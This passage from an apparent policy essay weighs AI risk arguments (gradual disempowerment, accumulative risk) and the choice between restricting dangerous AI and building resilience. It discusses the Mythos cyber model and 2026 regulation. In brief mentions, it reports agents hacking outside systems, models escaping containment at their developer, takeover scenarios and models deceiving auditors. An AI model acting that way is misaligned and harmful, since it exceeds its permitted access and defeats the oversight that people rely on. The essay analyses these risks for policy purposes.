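The same could happen elsewhere, and the losses could reinforce one another. Companies that have replaced their staff could use the profits to lobby for laws that favour further automation. Voters might object, but AI would by then produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes what they think. Any firm or country that kept people in charge on principle would risk losing to competitors that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider limits on AI's role only stopgaps, because competition would make them harder and harder to maintain.

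Among other remedies, they propose AI delegates that would faithfully represent each person's interests. But a co-author of the paper warns against treating delegates as the solution in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. A world with delegates would be better than one in which only states and corporations had capable AI, but such economic remedies tend to ignore where people's preferences come from. A delegate that loyally pursues what its owner wants offers little protection if AI-made culture has changed those wants.

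This argument complicates the advice on courts. A judge who takes months to read the filings delays the case and costs the client money, but Kulveit and colleagues see human judges as one of the ways people still hold power. Curl and colleagues also want to keep human judges, but they call this a value judgement, not an empirical claim. A government that sets out to remove obstacles to AI therefore has to decide which ones to keep.

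*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another route to catastrophe, which it calls "accumulative" risk. Many smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with "decisive" risk, which is a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a story set in 2040 in which no single AI system is superintelligent. Deepfakes have ruined trust in the news, automation has destroyed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and badly protected household devices give hackers a way into important networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, people don't believe official announcements, governments can't cooperate, and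 regional conflicts grow into wars.

Approving systems one at a time might not prevent this, because small risks add up. Suppose a regulator accepts any system with no more than a 1 percent chance per year of causing a serious failure. If a country adopts 50 such systems and their failures are unrelated, the chance of at least one serious failure in a year can reach about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If one failure can set off others, the country might face several at once. The AI Act requires each provider to judge whether the remaining risk from its own system is acceptable, but a provider is in no position to judge the combined risk from all the systems in use.

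Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but the world recovered from most of the disruption within a few years, so it is better evidence for a global crisis than for a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that nobody could track so many small harms. She sees this as a reason to build better monitoring, though she admits that researchers haven't yet worked out which warning signs to look for.

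The main reply to both arguments is that people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe societies that slide towards disaster, with each harm making the next one worse, while almost no one fights back. As counterexamples, he cites the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and the screenwriters' strike. He also expects countries to follow different paths. The EU's stronger worker protection, for instance, might soften the shock of lost jobs.

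History supports Jedlička's claim that people resist, but it doesn't show that they usually win. He says himself that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had power because studios needed scripts, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve little. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to strengthen the security forces that a revolt would face. Resistance therefore has the best chance while people's work is still needed, which is a reason to settle the rules on AI's role early. Jedlička also thinks that the most serious disruption could come from how people react to the expected arrival of powerful AI, as well as from the AI itself.

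The two arguments also depend on different forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes AI that can replace people in most of the roles that give them influence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this will take many decades, voters and workers will keep their bargaining power until then and can use it to correct mistakes. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires only widespread use of AI that is unreliable or easy to abuse, so slow progress in AI research would do less to prevent it.

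Neither argument is really a case against integration policy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of managing a gradual loss of control would have to happen "downstream", by shaping how society integrates AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. Kasirzadeh similarly recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system. She would add central oversight of the most advanced AI, because sector regulators would be too slow to stop a sudden takeover.

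### The option of refusing

Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, objects to the assumption that society has to integrate AI at all. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk published in November 2026, she argues that calling AI "normal" makes its spread sound like the next stage of progress. She thinks that people who predict doom and people who predict abundance both tell the public to give in to something inevitable, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's milder account still assumes that AI will keep spreading. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that the automation of American factories after the Second World War reflected the interests of companies and the military rather than neutral scientific progress.

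Watters is partly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor. They say people often have good reasons to delay adopting AI, and Curl and colleagues call their framework "fundamentally about agency". Its prediction that AI will spread slowly doesn't oblige anyone to adopt it. Watters also asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, and their claim that AI is a normal technology. The book and the claim are compatible, because a general-purpose technology can include many products that don't work.

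But her criticism does apply to much integration policy, which tends to address how an institution should use AI but not whether it should. The legal reforms, for example, are mostly ways to help AI deliver cheaper services. A serious programme would allow for rejecting a use of AI, as New York and Los Angeles have done in their schools and the EU has done with its bans.

Keeping AI out of a service can also harm people, and those harmed may not be the ones who decide. If New York barred AI from legal advice altogether, lawyers would be no worse off, but many people with a good defence against a debt collector would still lose their cases by default.

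Groups can also refuse AI much more easily than individuals can. A school district can turn down a product, but an employee whose manager requires it may have to use it or quit. The AI Act lets the person overseeing a high-risk system disregard its output, but a job applicant ranked by that system has to rely on other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, which restrict important decisions made by software alone.

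## Should governments restrict dangerous AI or prepare society to withstand it?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI models that could help criminals or escape control. They can choose nonproliferation, which means trying to keep most people from obtaining such models, or they can build resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose resilience.

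Restricting dangerous AI and preparing society to withstand it can work against each other. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, help hospitals and security researchers defend themselves, but wide access could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that governments can simply compromise between the two approaches.

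### The case for resilience

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list many measures that they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be. Some protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Others build knowledge, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts into government. They also list early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. They treat the open release of models separately because of the disagreement over superintelligence, and would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

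Their first objection to nonproliferation is that governments couldn't enforce it. In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Derek Thompson, they point out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and other states can match the leading models within months.

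Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, since training a leading model takes a huge number of them and few companies can make them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls on chips a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about. But chip controls do little to stop a dangerous capability from spreading once someone has published a model that has it.

They also think nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single barrier. Suppose each company with a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen. If ten companies have one, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If a licensing system cuts the number of companies to two, the chance falls to about 10 percent. But over seven years it rises to 51 percent, and a society that relied on the barrier would be unprepared when it failed. Having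 few models also makes each flaw more dangerous because more users share it, just as worms could spread so widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

Resilience may even be a competitive advantage. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life and argues that countries should care about the benefits left after paying for them. Suppose one country gains $500 billion a year from AI but loses $300 billion of it to accidents and attacks. A rival that starts two years later, gains $400 billion a year and loses only $100 billion of it would catch up six years after the first country started, then pull ahead.

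### Three marks of an extraordinary measure

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised *AI as Normal Technology* as one of the best pieces of writing on AI, then asked what would follow if it were wrong. He wrote that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He thinks AI's dangers are abnormal enough that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

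Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such "extraordinary" interventions have three features. They restrict an activity because of expected rather than actual harm. They limit the freedom of people or companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. They also bypass normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order. A measure may have only one or two of these features, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be.

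A presidential order banning open-weight models before any of them had caused a disaster would have all three. The same ban passed by Congress would have two. Voluntary testing before release would rank low on the scale, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it could give defenders useful time. They worry mostly about escalation, because a government that wants to prevent access to dangerous capabilities will need ever stricter rules if models keep getting cheaper to train. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would accept government approval of every new model or limits on where AI researchers can travel.

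Their main historical warning is the US government's effort to restrict encryption. The government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, because it feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

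This shows how a government focused on criminals can restrict a tool that mostly protects people. But encryption was unusually hard to control because the code fitted on a T-shirt. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, take up about 1.5 terabytes, and serving it to many users takes dozens of specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A leading model is therefore easier to restrict than encryption was, at least until somebody publishes or steals its weights.

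### Hospitals and DNA orders

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and worms did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, paying outsiders to report flaws and getting better at distributing fixes, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

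Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to AI to go smoothly. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have weak defences. They also want the rewards for reporting security flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

They make a similar argument about biological weapons. AI may make some information easier to find, but an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can act at those later steps, for example by having companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders. Screening helps whether a dangerous customer got advice from a chatbot or from another source.

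But mandatory screening also has two of the marks of an extraordinary measure. It would restrict lawful businesses that aren't responsible for terrorism, and it would do so before a disaster. It is still easier to justify than a ban on open models, because it affects one narrow activity and leaves everyone else free to use AI. So Narayanan and Kapoor accept some precautionary restrictions, but they want governments to put them close to the harm instead of on the general-purpose tool.

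Narayanan and Kapoor blame the way the American government works for how little is invested in resilience. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local authorities to act on what they are told. Decades of added procedures and veto points have made all of this slow. But a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, and voters may like the idea of making those companies bear the cost.

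This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation. A government that is bad at ordinary policymaking may also fail to build resilience. They acknowledge the problem and warn that governments that don't improve may be forced into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective.

### What a few months can buy

People who favour restrictions have three main replies. One is that society can't recover from some harms. It can learn from a bank failure or a computer worm and prepare better for the next one, but extinction would leave no one to learn from it. A severe pandemic would leave survivors who could adapt, but that wouldn't help the people it killed. Resilience works best against harms that start small or happen repeatedly.

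Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban some of them, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options, and users can remove the safeguards that remain.

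Finally, defence takes time, even outside slow-moving institutions such as hospitals. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

A simple calculation shows how much a delay might help. Suppose a country has 1,000 poorly protected hospitals and can secure 100 a month. Once attackers have a new AI tool, they break into 2 percent of the unprotected hospitals each month. If the tool becomes available just as the work begins, the attackers will succeed about 110 times before every hospital is secure. If it becomes available six months later, 600 hospitals will already be secure and the attackers will succeed only about 20 times. But if the hospitals don't start work until the attacks begin, the delay only postpones the 110 break-ins.

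Restriction and resilience can therefore support each other, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access to a powerful model might help in the short run. They disagree with their opponents about how long governments can keep up the limits and whether they would use the time well.

### The Mythos experiment

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and temporarily restricted access to it. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public but, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave access to large companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage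 credits.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called on governments to treat cyber capabilities like those of Mythos Preview as an urgent national security risk, while sceptics suspected hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found some support for both views. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

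The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262 percent above their 2025 average, but Project Glasswing had greatly increased spending on the search for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked software tool, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability.

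Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a later study comparing 13 companies that had access with others that did not. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws relative to 267 Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic had excluded, and about 40 percent more relative to 26 large companies outside China. The second comparison is probably fairer, because big companies were also increasing their use of other AI security tools. Neither is a proper experiment, because Anthropic had chosen the 13.

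Fixing the flaws proved much harder than finding them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The number fixed was low partly because maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it is disclosed.

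But the backlog lasted well beyond 90 days. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, reported that only 202 of the 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed in September. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious, while the maintainers called only 51.3 percent serious. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic says it withholds them because publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers.

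The ledger seems to undercount fixes. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421, and Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing the model, so the ledger evidently omits much of the partners' work on their own products. Even so, the project shows the value and limits of a delay. Large companies with security teams used the time well, while volunteers fell behind. Hospitals benefit only when a fix exists and someone has installed it.

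In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The public therefore got a model of this class after waiting about two months, but without its full hacking ability. In October Anthropic gave qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

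Anthropic made all these decisions itself. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, notes that releasing a model like Mythos Preview to everyone without warning would probably have been legal in the United States. Supporters of regulation can reasonably object that the next company might be less careful.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company can hold back its own model, but the delay ends when someone else publishes an equally capable one. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed models in general ability since January. The latest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), is similar. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro reached its scores 93 days after closed models had, and Amazon's Ergo reached its scores 177 days after.

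The gap in hacking ability may be slightly longer. In July AISI put it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months for the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3. The July and October estimates use different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap grew.

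If open-weight models were six to seven months behind Mythos Preview, they would have matched it between early October and early November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos was an unusually large jump. According to Mediafax's summary, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the summer, scored 32 percent when CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested its ability to exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on the same benchmark.

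By November the gap looked much smaller. The evaluation firm Vals tested how well models could attack simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81 percent of the objectives, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek completed 73 percent, Mediafax reported. Each attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3. OpenAI's model had a clearer lead in the harder of the two simulations, completing 27 of 31 objectives to DeepSeek's 21.

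These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting access provides a delay of months, not years, but they don't show that such a delay is worthless. Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

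The Mythos case also tests restrictions only against misuse. Keeping a model away from criminals does not stop it from escaping control inside the company that built it, as OpenAI's containment failures showed. To reduce that risk, restrictions would have to cover training and internal use as well as release.

### What governments and companies chose in 2026

The most prominent proposals of 2026 dealt with that earlier stage. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The letter asked for the means to slow AI down, not for an immediate slowdown.

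Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further. After calling for a slowdown in September, he proposed legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require leading companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. These measures mostly produce information, so they fit a resilience strategy. But the legislation would also let the government block risky training, and it would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both are restrictions, though Congress would have to pass them like any other law. Amodei opposes a general pause.

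Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself. The charge is somewhat convincing for testing and paperwork, which cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. But a leading company loses little by waiting if its rivals have to wait too.

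Foreign rivals are a bigger problem for the plan. If a 90-day wait delayed each new American model by the full 90 days, and Chinese companies didn't wait, American companies would lose nearly all of the 93-day lead Raschka measured over Kimi K3.1 Pro. The real loss could be smaller, because American companies could use the time for other work, and Chinese companies may depend partly on American advances. Still, a waiting period that applied in only one country would be hard to sustain.

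The White House chose voluntary commitments in its September 29 Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord is closer to resilience than to restriction, because audits produce information without preventing a release. Its weakness is that companies can presumably leave. A separate White House framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities left out open-weight models as of August, according to The Next Web, even though nobody can withdraw those models once they are released.

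The European Union has the strongest legal powers of these. Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluating models helps governments prepare, and restricting sales is a form of nonproliferation backed by ordinary law. The Commission may soon test these powers. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had hacked outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such incidents because it exempts research.

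### What both sides accept

The two sides agree on more than their public arguments suggest. In July 2025 some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint essay that followed in Asterisk that November, sets out what they agree on.

Both sides think alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions by itself. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want governments to employ people who understand the technology. They agree that it would be dangerous for a company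 to secretly make rapid advances by automating AI research, though only *AI 2027* predicts an intelligence explosion.

The two sides still disagree about whether safeguards could control a superhuman AI that isn't aligned. Some of their shared forecasts already look doubtful. For example, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026. But the policies they both support don't depend on that forecast, and faster progress makes it more urgent to know what companies are building.

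Winter and Bullock call their version of this approach "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well if that becomes necessary. Companies would publish some information and report more sensitive details to a government agency in confidence. The burden on companies could be small. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

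They also want rules that can adapt. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could update such a threshold much faster than a legislature. Governments could also write "if-then" rules, which take effect only when something specific happens, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test.

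Winter and Bullock reject early licensing and a moratorium, but they want governments to spend almost unlimited money on preparation. They argue that if AI proves as important as the Industrial Revolution, even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost. The same reasoning would justify almost any project, since almost any project could claim a small chance of helping. Their stronger argument is that hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waits for an emergency will have to act without either.

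The table applies the two sides' arguments to six measures. "Not normal" means that strong AGI arrives within about a decade.

| Measure | If AI is normal | If AI is not normal | Helps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which uses cause harm | Gives early warning of loss of control | Both |
| Outside audits | Find faults that companies miss or hide | Help, unless a model can deceive the auditors | Both |
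| Government expertise | Improves ordinary regulation | Allows a faster response in an emergency | Both |
| Licensing of powerful models | Reduces competition | Makes developers easier to monitor | Mainly not normal |
| Limits on open weights | Take tools away from defenders and researchers | Prevent a release that nobody can undo | Mainly not normal |
| A pause | Delays benefits | Gives time for safety research if rivals also stop | Mainly not normal |

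The entries for the last three measures are not certain. Even if AI is normal, limits on open weights could be useful when they give defenders a few months to fix a serious flaw. A pause that only the most careful companies obeyed could do harm even if AI is not normal. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can learn to live safely with AI only if competition between its developers is stable enough, and a pause would depend on the same condition.

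A government could adopt the first three measures now and write if-then rules for the others. The hard part is choosing a trigger that would activate the rules in time. The speed of AI research is an obvious candidate, since METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can measure it. But METR needed the company's permission, so a government using this trigger would first need the legal power to see the evidence.
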